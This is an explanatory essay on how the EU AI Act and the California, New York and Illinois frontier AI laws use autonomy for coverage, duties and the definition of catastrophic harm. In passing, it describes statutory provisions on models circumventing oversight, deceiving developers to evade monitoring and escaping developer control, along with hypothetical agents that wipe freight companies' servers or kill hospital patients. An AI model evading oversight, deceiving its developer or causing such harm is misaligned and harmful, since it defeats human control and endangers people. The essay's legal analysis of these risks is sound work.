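# Autonomy in frontier AI law: a criterion for coverage in the EU, an element of harm in US states

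## What the laws cover and the three places autonomy can appear in them

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union included such rules in its AI Act, a broad regulation that entered into force in August 2024. California followed in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. One of the worries behind these laws is autonomy, the degree to which an AI model or system acts without human direction or approval, but the EU and the states use the concept differently. In the EU, a model's level of autonomy can help bring it under the strictest tier of rules. The three states use computing power and revenue to decide which companies their laws cover, and autonomy matters mostly in the definition of the catastrophe that a developer has to guard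 against.

### AI agents and the software around them

The difference matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, usually over many steps. Suppose a small wholesaler wants its customers to pay their overdue invoices. At first, an employee pastes the list of debtors into a chat window and asks a model for a polite reminder. The model writes the text and the employee does everything else. The wholesaler then connects the same model to its mailbox and accounting software. Now the model looks up who owes what and drafts the reminders, but someone has to click "send". After a month, the owner lets the agent send the emails, read the replies, agree to instalment plans and record the payments without approval, with a summary every Friday.

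Between the first version and the last, the wholesaler changed the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and permission to act, but nobody retrained the model. Training still matters, since a weak model would lose track of the task after a few emails whatever its permissions. Roughly, training limits how much a model can do unaided, and the scaffold and permissions determine how much of that it is allowed to do. The developer controls the training, while a customer often controls the rest. A description of a model's autonomy therefore has to specify which tools the model has and whose approval it acts with.

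Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws define an agent. In its FAQ on the act, the European Commission describes broad agreement that an agent must take in information from its environment and act in ways that may affect it. The Commission adds that the existing legal categories are enough to cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks), and it usually also counts as an AI system because someone has added an interface and other components to the model.

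Those two categories have separate rules. The wholesaler's invoice agent is a system, and the AI Act sets requirements for systems in "high-risk" uses. These requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the amended text of *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The state laws have no high-risk tier. They regulate the developers of models, so the comparable part of the AI Act is its chapter on general-purpose models.

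### The four laws

That chapter applies to providers, the act's word for developers and others who put a model on the market, and it adds heavier duties for models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in the heavier tier if it has "high impact capabilities", regardless of the provider's revenue. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).

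The state laws share a template set by *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York adopted most of that template when it amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois built on both laws in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315. In all three, a frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, a defined list of serious events. Only large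 frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

| Law | Who falls under it | Who carries the heavier duties | Who enforces it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Providers of systemic-risk models (presumption above 10^25 operations; no revenue test) | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
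| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same compute test, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same revenue test | Attorney General, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
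| Illinois, SB 315 | Same compute test | Same revenue test | Attorney General, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Because the compute figures differ tenfold, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls in the EU's heavier tier but outside all three state laws. A start-up that trains past 10^26 operations before it earns much money faces the heavier EU duties at once, but only the lighter duties in the states. A small laboratory inside a rich conglomerate, however, counts as large under the affiliates clause.

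The EU's fines start a year after its duties because Article 113 delays Article 101, which contains the fines, until the act's general start date. SB 53 names no start date, so it took effect on the first of January after its enactment, under California's default rule for ordinary statutes. Until the end of 2026, developers are subject only to the EU and California laws.

The Illinois law has two start dates, and accounts of it disagree on which one applies to the framework duty. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, gives 1 January 2027 for the act as a whole, and from that day a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without a disclosure statement on file. The statute begins the framework duty on 1 January 2028, along with a yearly independent audit that neither of the other states requires. One sentence in Davis Wright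 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* also places transparency reports and incident reports under 2028, but the statute does not delay either, so on a plain reading both begin in 2027.

Older summaries of New York's law can also mislead, because they give a test based on $100 million of spending on computing power. That test was in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. She had negotiated a rewrite with the legislature and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending act repeals the whole earlier article and replaces it with one that uses the 10^26 and $500 million figures and has no spending test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* likewise describes a revenue threshold replacing the old compute-based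 definition of a large developer.

### Three jobs for one word

A term can determine whom a statute covers, determine what those people must do, or help define the harm that the statute addresses. Alcohol has all three roles in ordinary law. A licensing act covers a bar because the bar sells alcohol, and may require it to turn away drunk customers, while a separate law on dangerous driving may count the driver's intoxication as part of the offence. A regulator or company must be able to establish whether a coverage term applies before anything goes wrong, whereas someone deciding whether a harm has occurred can apply the terms in its definition to an actual event.

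**Coverage.** On their wording alone, the EU AI Act and two of the state laws all include autonomy in their coverage rules, because the rest of each law builds on a definition that mentions it. Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". California's SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and New York copied that phrase.

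"Varying levels" sets no minimum, though, so the phrase excludes almost no models. A model that drafts one reminder in a chat window meets the definition as easily as an agent that chases debtors for a month. The compute threshold determines which models are covered. Illinois offers a check on this, because its legislature left the phrase out. SB 315 borrows its definition of artificial intelligence from a state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. That definition has much the same wording as the EU's about inferring outputs from inputs, but it doesn't mention autonomy. If the phrase affected coverage in California, Illinois ought to cover a noticeably different set of models. But it's hard to think of a frontier model that would meet only one of the two definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine describe Illinois's definitions as closely tracking those of the other two states.

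The word "almost" is needed because a court could narrow the definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the EU definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the act authoritatively. The court could one day read a minimum level of autonomy into Article 3(1), which might exclude software that acts only on a person's direct command. With a minimum that low, the definition would still cover every frontier model.

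Autonomy also has a second, more serious role in EU coverage, though not in the ordinary case. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the heavier tier, and nobody has to assess how independently it can act. The Commission can also place a particular model in that tier by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Level of autonomy is one of several criteria for that decision listed in Annex XIII. The act's preamble, in a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes these individual decisions as a complement to the threshold. The Commission likewise refers to designating "additional models" in its questions and answers on general-purpose models.

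Although autonomy is a supplementary criterion, the European Commission writes that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The state laws contain no comparable power to designate models, so they do not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however independently it can act.

California's statute suggests why all four sets of lawmakers start from compute. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide coverage. The department must consider whether a developer can tell that the law will apply to it before it begins to train or deploy a model, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A developer can plan its training compute in advance and measure it afterwards. By contrast, the invoice agent's autonomy depended on a scaffold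 that the model's developer may never have seen. But a compute total reveals very little about whether a model can run a long task unaided, and the EU's supplementary route exists partly to cover models that are more capable than expected from their training compute.

**Duties.** Autonomy affects developers' duties in both the EU and the US states. In the EU, providers of systemic-risk models must manage those models' risks, and the European Commission includes a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents among the things they must consider. The details are in the Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their obligations. In California, New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer's framework must address the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase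 that appears in all three laws. All three also require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These duties can apply even if a company has never released its model to customers, because they also cover what happens inside the company.

The state laws and the AI Act differ most clearly on harm. The states' definition of catastrophic risk includes certain crimes and cyberattacks only where a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and it separately lists a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent condition, so a provider of a systemic-risk model has to address a serious cyber risk whether or not a person is directing the attack.

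The states put autonomy in their definition of catastrophic risk, and much of the rest of each law relies on that definition. The framework consists of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, a large developer's transparency report summarizes assessments of it, and two of the four kinds of critical safety incident refer to it. A large frontier developer that expects a person to be meaningfully supervising the model during a cyberattack can therefore argue that the autonomy clause doesn't cover the risk, and so doesn't require its framework to address it.

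## How the EU uses autonomy to decide which models carry extra obligations

In the EU, a model's autonomy can help determine whether it carries extra obligations, before anyone has to define a harm. But this usually depends on training compute, and the Commission has to consider how far a model can act by itself only when it designates a model individually.

### Capability, with compute as the stand-in

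Both routes apply only to general-purpose AI models. The act defines these by their generality, which is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. Autonomy is not a criterion. For example, the Commission describes a model trained with 10^24 operations to play chess or video games. Such a model might play unsupervised for days, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it performs only a narrow set of tasks, so the Commission can't move it into the heavier tier.

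Article 51(1)(a) makes "high-impact capabilities" the test for general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the test is relative. The Commission writes in its guidelines that it does not read the phrase as a fixed level of capability and expects the level to change over time. An unchanged model that was among the best in 2024 could therefore fail the test in 2026.

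The act calls for measuring a model's capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the Commission is to specify in delegated acts (secondary laws that the AI Act authorizes it to make). In the meantime, nearly all classifications rest on the presumption in Article 51(2), which covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law that postponed the high-risk rules, seems not to have changed Article 51 or Article 52, since the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no amendments to them.

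The compute total covers more than the first large training run. According to the preamble text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, it also includes synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. Compute used for reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through long tasks therefore counts. But the total measures the number of operations, so using the same amount of compute to improve the model's poetry would add just as much.

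A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so under the Commission's guidelines, they should estimate the total before the large training run starts and report it to two significant figures. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting the computing power it uses for the whole life of the model.

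Read by itself, Article 51(1)(a) covers any model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute, and Article 52 requires the provider of any such model to notify the Commission. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, only compute triggers notification until the Commission adopts a delegated act. The trigger is either the 10^25 threshold or a separate threshold for companies that modify a model which already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of an unusually capable small model could therefore be subject to the heavier duties in principle without having to notify the Commission. It would also have no agreed test for whether those duties apply, so in practice the Commission would have to intervene.

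A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding anything else that bears on the model's capabilities, including its architecture, context length (how much text it can take in at once) and "expected tool use". Expected tool use is the closest the ordinary route comes to considering autonomy. Submitting the arguments does not suspend the heavier duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

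### Designation and Annex XIII

Even after accepting such arguments, the Commission can return the same model to the heavier tier by designating it. Under Article 51(1)(b), it can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who support the AI Office. Article 52(4) ties the alert to the ground in Article 90 that the panel suspects a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

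The act also provides for a more routine kind of designation. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1) without relying on Annex XIII. The provider's heavier duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider for failing to notify. A designation on Annex XIII grounds involves no earlier breach, so the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

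Annex XIII contains seven criteria, and the Commission has to take all of them into account.

| Point | What the Commission considers | Figure given in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | None |
| (c) | Training compute, or related measures such as estimated cost, time or energy use | None |
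| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for each | None |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and its tools | None |
| (f) | High impact on the EU's internal market because of the model's reach | Presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
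| (g) | Number of registered end-users | None |

Reach is the only criterion in the annex with a numerical threshold, and the negotiations help to explain why. A compromise text in the files of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, classified models by training compute and number of business users. The final act uses compute for the presumption in Article 51 and puts the number of business users in the annex, with a separate presumption. The compromise text did not use autonomy to classify models, and the final act sets no threshold for it.

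Point (e) treats autonomy as part of a broader criterion. The Commission must take into account the model's "benchmarks and evaluations", "including considering" a list of factors that ends with "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". Autonomy is therefore something to consider when evaluating capabilities, but point (e) sets no minimum level, doesn't specify its weight relative to the other criteria and prescribes no test. A designation based on autonomy seems to need some kind of evaluation behind it, and a provider's claim that its new model is "fully autonomous" wouldn't obviously count as one.

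Recital 111 differs slightly from point (e). It lists autonomy as if it were a separate criterion, alongside the training data and the number of users, and describes the decision as an "overall assessment". A recital can help a court interpret an article or annex but can't override it, so point (e) is the safer guide. The difference would probably change few outcomes, because the Commission has to consider everything on the list anyway.

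A bigger problem is that the terms are unclear. The act's preamble describes an AI system's autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, but the annex does not adapt this description to a model that is not yet part of a system. "Scalability" has no definition. It could mean how much a model improves with more computing power or how easily someone can run a thousand copies of it, which is a different concern.

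A model has no tools until someone connects it to them, as the wholesaler did with its mailbox and accounting software, and point (e) does not specify whose connections count. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for "expected tool use", which suggests that the provider's plans count. Recital 111 supports a wider view because, according to it, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, "or when deployers interact with the model". The Commission could therefore reasonably consider what customers have built, at least if many of them have built it.

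The European Commission states in its FAQ on the act, citing point (e), that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". This rules out treating autonomy as a minor factor, but it doesn't make autonomy sufficient on its own, since a factor can be decisive by tipping a close assessment. The FAQ gives no example and specifies no level of autonomy. The Commission's separate questions and answers on general-purpose models list capability evaluations, user numbers, scalability and access to tools as sample criteria, but not autonomy. That list is only illustrative, so the two texts don't conflict, but they hardly suggest a settled doctrine.

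In the same FAQ answer, the Commission calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage" because the technology is recent and changing quickly. It also mentions a call for tenders for technical assistance, one part of which covers evaluating the safety and security of agents. So the AI Office was still looking for outside help with the kind of evidence that point (e) requires.

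### The record of designations

The Commission has given no official sign that it has designated any model on Annex XIII grounds. Article 52(6) requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information, and any designation should appear there. The Commission's page for Article 52 links to the 2025 guidelines but not to a list.

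*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission's account of the powers it gained in August 2026, names no designated model. It describes notifications, requests for information, fines and "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which it calls "a first tool of choice". The Commission took its first formal step on 29 August 2026 by sending requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

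An unofficial website that calls a model "designated" is not evidence against this, because models trained with more than 10^25 operations are in the heavier tier without any designation, and the writer may have used the wrong word. A designation could conceivably go unannounced for reasons of confidentiality, but the act requires the list itself to be published.

Timing is part of the explanation. Article 52 has applied since August 2025, but the chapter covering the scientific panel's alerts has applied only since 2 August 2026. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, published that month, describes the 60-expert panel as new.

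*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an article from the regulatory news service MLex, reported on an internal document that ranked the secondary legislation planned for the year. Procedural rules for general-purpose models were near the top, and a set of rules for fining proceedings against providers is now on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Commission had moved other items down the list, including the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. It can still designate models, because that power rests on the act itself, but providers shouldn't count on learning in 2026 how it would weigh autonomy against, say, a small number of users.

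The Commission has done groundwork for further rules, although it hasn't issued them. Its in-house research service, the JRC (2025), ran a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risks, and published six reports from that work. It's also possible that no model has needed designating. If every model that matched the frontier so far also passed 10^25 operations, the Commission would have had no reason to use Annex XIII, and that alone would explain the lack of designations.

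### A capable agent below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and finds that it can complete day-long tasks unaided. Given a faulty program and a terminal in the morning, it can find the errors, rewrite the code and test the result by evening. Its training compute is forty times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model, but less than half the EU's systemic-risk threshold and one twenty-fifth of the threshold in the state laws. To trigger the EU presumption, the company would have to train it with another 6 × 10^24 operations.

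The company doesn't have to notify the Commission, so the Commission first has to learn about the model from another source. It then needs evaluations showing what the model can do and how much help it needs, and the reliability of such tests is a large question of its own. Even if the tests confirm the company's account that the model can work unaided for a day, the Commission can't conclude that a day is long enough, because the act sets no minimum duration. It has to compare the model with the most advanced ones. If those also work unaided for about a day, the model matches them in at least one respect, but if they can do so for a week, it falls short of them in that respect.

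Matching the leading models in one respect may not be enough for designation. Suppose the model equals them on long tasks but is well behind in science, languages and general knowledge. Article 3(64) refers to "capabilities" in the plural, without specifying whether a model must match the frontier in all of them. The "overall assessment" in Recital 111 suggests that the Commission should consider the model as a whole, in which case its modest compute and gaps in knowledge weigh against designation. The FAQ's "can be decisive" fits better with the view that one sufficiently serious capability can be enough. Neither text settles the question, and no court has had occasion to decide it.

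The Commission's strongest case would probably combine several parts of the annex. It could point out that the model handles a wide range of tasks without additional training, that it works with ordinary tools such as a browser and a terminal, and that customers run many copies at once. A decision based on autonomy alone would be harder to defend in court.

The Commission can designate a model more easily if many businesses have access to it. Under point (f), a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for equivalent impact as an alternative to equivalent capabilities. Evidence of autonomy then supports a decision that the Commission might have reached without it. A plain chatbot with as many business users would face the same presumption. An obscure agent is therefore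 harder to designate than a popular one with the same abilities, even though it could still do a great deal of damage in a single customer's network.

If the Commission designates the model, then from the day the company learns of the decision it must start evaluating the model, managing its risks, reporting serious incidents and securing it. Six months later, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons". Progress by other companies could presumably count as such a reason, because the standard is relative. If competitors have by then released models that work unaided for a week, the company's model is further from the frontier and the case for keeping the designation is weaker, even though the model is just as able to act unsupervised as when it was designated.

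Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations gives excellent answers but loses track after a few steps of any practical task. Its provider has to notify the Commission, and the heavier duties apply as soon as the model meets the threshold. The provider could cite the model's weak autonomy to seek an exemption, but this argument would carry limited weight. The Commission considers everything that bears on capability, including how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and here the compute is three times the threshold. A model that matches the best models in chemistry has high-impact capabilities even if it can't complete a simple task such as booking a train ticket.

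The reason a model shows little autonomy also matters. An inability to sustain a task is evidence about the model's capabilities. But if the model could sustain the task and the provider has only withheld tools or capped session length, the Commission will treat those limits as mitigations. Its guidelines reject mitigations as grounds for leaving the tier, because the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. Low autonomy will therefore rarely get a large model out of the heavier tier, though the Commission can bring a small model in partly because of its high autonomy.

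### Is a criterion without a number worth having?

The main argument for Annex XIII is that a compute threshold will miss some capable models. In explaining its 10^23 figure, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and Recital 111 describes it as only one of the relevant approximations. The recital also anticipates better algorithms. As these make training more efficient, developers can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations, and more models that deserve attention will fall below a fixed threshold.

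The Commission has the power to lower the compute threshold. But a threshold of 3 × 10^24 would cover every unremarkable model of similar size along with the day-long agent, and all their providers would have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. Designation lets the Commission single out the agent. It also lets the Commission wait for evidence from actual use, whereas a model's training compute is usually fixed before customers discover what the model can do.

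Critics can fairly object to how much discretion this gives the Commission. The annex assigns no weights to its seven criteria, and Article 52(4) provides that the Commission "may" designate a model. It could designate one company's agent but not a rival's similar agent, and find support in the criteria for both choices. EU law limits this discretion. The Commission has to give reasons, the provider can challenge the decision in court, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before an adverse individual decision. Under the guidelines, the Commission gives a provider a draft decision and access to the file when it intends to reject the provider's rebuttal. A provider facing designation should presumably get at least as much.

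These safeguards are better at catching careless decisions than debatable ones. A court can check whether the Commission considered autonomy, but it has little basis for ruling that the Commission gave autonomy too much weight, because the act doesn't say how much weight it should get. The Commission can also decline to designate a model that fits the criteria, even after an alert from the scientific panel, because Article 52 does not require it to act.

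A related complaint is that providers can't predict whether they will be designated. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use, but not whether officials will find its agent "equivalent" to models that other companies have yet to release. The Commission would presumably answer that designation has no retroactive effect, so nobody risks a fine for guessing wrong. That makes the process fairer, but it doesn't give companies time to prepare. A company planning a run above the threshold has months to get its evaluations and security ready. The guidelines give a designated company no transition period, so it has to comply at once, with only whatever warning the hearing provides. That could be a serious problem for a start-up with thirty employees. Even a short, non-binding note on how the AI Office assesses autonomy would help, but the Commission has postponed its work on the designation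 criteria.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that somebody has to raise the alarm. The preamble, as reproduced in *Recital 113* by the data-protection firm DATUREX, relies on the AI Office's own monitoring, supplemented by the panel's alerts. Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, and since August the AI Office has been able to fine them for incorrect or misleading answers. According to Verdict, it has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Those channels are for reporting suspected breaches, however, and an employee worried about the company's day-long agent would be reporting a capability, which may not involve any breach.

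The documentation duty also has a gap, because it exempts providers who release their models under free and open-source licences, under certain conditions, unless the model is already in the systemic-risk tier. The AI Office may therefore have no documentation on an open model below the threshold. This may matter less than it seems, because anyone can download such a model, including the 60 members of the panel, and news of an unusually capable one tends to spread within days. A closed model that a few corporate customers use for long private tasks is more likely to escape notice. Its documentation exists, but the AI Office will see it only if someone there has a reason to ask for it. Until then, the company has only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model provider.

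## How California, New York and Illinois use autonomy to define catastrophic harm

The three state laws have no counterpart to the EU's designation of models, so no official has to judge a model's autonomy to decide whether the law covers it. Autonomy matters later, when a covered developer works out which dangers count as a "catastrophic risk". California defined that term in SB 53 and the other two states copied the definition, so this section examines California's wording.

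AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c). The definition has four parts: a kind of risk, a link to the developer, a minimum amount of harm and a list of things a model might do. A danger has to satisfy all four, and autonomy matters only in the list.

### The risk, the developer and the size of the harm

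SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but defines neither word. In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to affect decisions. The statute doesn't attach a probability to either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-dollar loss is an expected loss of $1 million, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether that risk is material.

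The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. "Storage" covers the risk of a model being stolen from the company's servers, and "use" covers a model that the company has never released. Material contribution is a fairly loose test, since the developer doesn't have to be the main cause. The bill New York's legislature originally passed was stricter. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in it. The rewrite of the bill dropped both conditions, so a developer can't now dismiss a risk just because a criminal who misused its model would deserve most of the blame.

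The harm must also involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property loss and damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. Property can be intangible, which presumably includes erased data. A fall in share prices doesn't count, because section 22757.16 excludes lost equity value. If an attack destroys $300 million of equipment and data and the victim's shares then lose $5 billion, the total is still $300 million. It is less clear whether lost sales count, because a factory that stands idle for a month has lost income but not obviously "property".

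All of the harm must come from a "single incident", which may matter more for agents than the dollar figure does. Suppose a thousand copies of one agent each steal $2 million from a different company over six months. The total is $2 billion, but the statute doesn't specify whether this is one incident or a thousand. A court might well see a single incident if one person launched all the copies with one plan, but that would be much harder to argue if a thousand customers' agents each developed the same behaviour separately.

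An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have made the first of those cases easy to decide. It covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing.

| Element | Draft of July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
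| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, excluding equity value |
| Unit of harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Only without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with "limited human intervention" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
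| Models | Any foundation model of a covered developer | Frontier models only |

Only the change to the casualty figure clearly broadened the definition. The other changes mostly narrowed it, and the one on cyberattacks gave autonomy a role it hadn't had before.

### What the model has to do

The definition lists three kinds of conduct. The weapons clause covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This clause does not require autonomy, since the model can be a chatbot that answers questions while a person buys the ingredients, mixes them and releases the result. Gluck calls expert-level assistance a relatively high standard, but it applies to the quality of the help rather than the model's independence.

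The unsupervised-conduct clause requires the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Its conduct must also be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the July draft, a cyberattack counted regardless of who was in control, and the other crimes counted if they involved only "limited human intervention". A theft by an agent that a human corrected a few times could have met the July test, but those corrections may be enough to exclude it under the final wording.

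The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), lists changes meant to answer opponents' concerns, including "narrowing and refining various definitions". The list does not explain why an autonomy condition was added to cyberattacks. Yet the analysis describes how AI lowers technical barriers for attackers, including state-sponsored ones, which is a concern more about assistance than about agents acting alone. SB 53's findings likewise refer to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". One plausible explanation for the condition is that help with hacking is hard to separate from ordinary help with programming. Explaining a flaw in a program helps someone fix it as much as exploit it, and developers may have objected to assessing every such case.

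The list of crimes also poses a problem because murder and theft depend on what a person knew or intended, and the clause puts a hypothetical human in the model's place without specifying that human's state of mind. Suppose an agent managing a hospital's electricity switches off a circuit to save power, and 60 patients on ventilators die. This might be murder if the human knew what the circuit supplied, but if the human was only careless, it would be manslaughter at most, which isn't on the list. The clause could therefore exclude an accident in which an agent kills more than 50 people.

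The loss-of-control clause covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It doesn't mention human oversight, but evading control implies acting independently of human direction. The model itself must do the evading, so stealing a model doesn't by itself trigger the clause. The casualty and property thresholds still apply, so an escape that threatens nobody isn't enough. "Evading" suggests more than a jammed stop button, although the statute doesn't require the model to intend to evade control. The hospital's agent probably wouldn't qualify if the staff could have switched it off at any moment but didn't notice what it was doing.

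Three exclusions apply to the whole list. One lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This mainly limits the weapons clause, and it is debatable whether it covers a model that assembles a usable recipe from fragments in fifty separate papers. Another excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful military cyber operation.

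The last exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Without that condition, the exclusion could be a large loophole, because an agent always combines a model with other software. If the model had selected a harmful command, a developer couldn't rely on the exclusion just because a customer's scaffold sent it.

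### One attack under three kinds of supervision

Suppose a former contractor wants to cripple a group of freight companies and has an agent built on a frontier model. The agent finds a flaw in the scheduling software that all the companies use, spreads through their networks and wipes their servers. Replacing the equipment and rebuilding the data costs $2 billion. Assume the risk was foreseeable and material, the model and its developer materially contributed, and this was a single incident. Only the contractor's actions during the attack vary.

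The contractor types in the goal on Friday evening and leaves the agent to work alone over the weekend, and by Sunday it has wiped the servers. This meets the definition. The more natural reading is that an instruction starts the conduct and oversight has to happen while the conduct is going on. A lawyer could argue that choosing the target was a human intervention, but then the clause would cover little except agents that attack without anyone asking them to.

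**The contractor reads and approves every step.** The agent proposes each command, and the contractor checks it, sometimes corrects it and then lets it run. The freight companies still lose $2 billion, but the attack now falls outside the unsupervised-conduct clause. This is true even though the supervisor is the criminal, because the clause refers to meaningful human oversight without mentioning the human's intentions. Any one of oversight, intervention or supervision seems to be enough to exclude the attack, provided it is meaningful.

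The supervised attack is probably outside the definition, even with the loss-of-control clause. The contractor is presumably breaking the developer's terms of use and has got past its safeguards. Because the clause says "developer or user", one could argue that the model is "evading" the developer's control even while it obeys its user. But on that reading nearly every misuse of a model would be an evasion, and the lawmakers would have had little reason to put a condition on cyberattacks. Courts tend to avoid readings that make other words in a statute pointless. The July draft would have covered the attack, because the model at least assisted in it.

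**The contractor approves without reading.** The agent asks for permission 400 times in an hour, and the contractor clicks "approve" each time. These approvals have no effect on what happens. The word "meaningful" must exclude some kinds of oversight, and unread approvals are an obvious example, so the better reading is that the attack meets the definition. But the contractor could have refused any request, and a court might treat the power to stop an agent as supervision whether or not anyone uses it.

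Under section 5 of California's SB 53, courts must construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, which gives some support for counting the attack. New York's act has no such instruction.

In a more realistic case, the contractor might read the first 20 requests carefully and then lose interest, or ignore everything except the final request to wipe the servers. The clause applies to "conduct" without specifying whether that means the whole operation or each step in it. If it means the whole operation, one careful decision at the end might count as meaningful oversight of everything before it. If it means each step, only some of the attack was supervised, and somebody has to decide whether the supervised or unsupervised steps caused the damage.

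### The New York and Illinois versions

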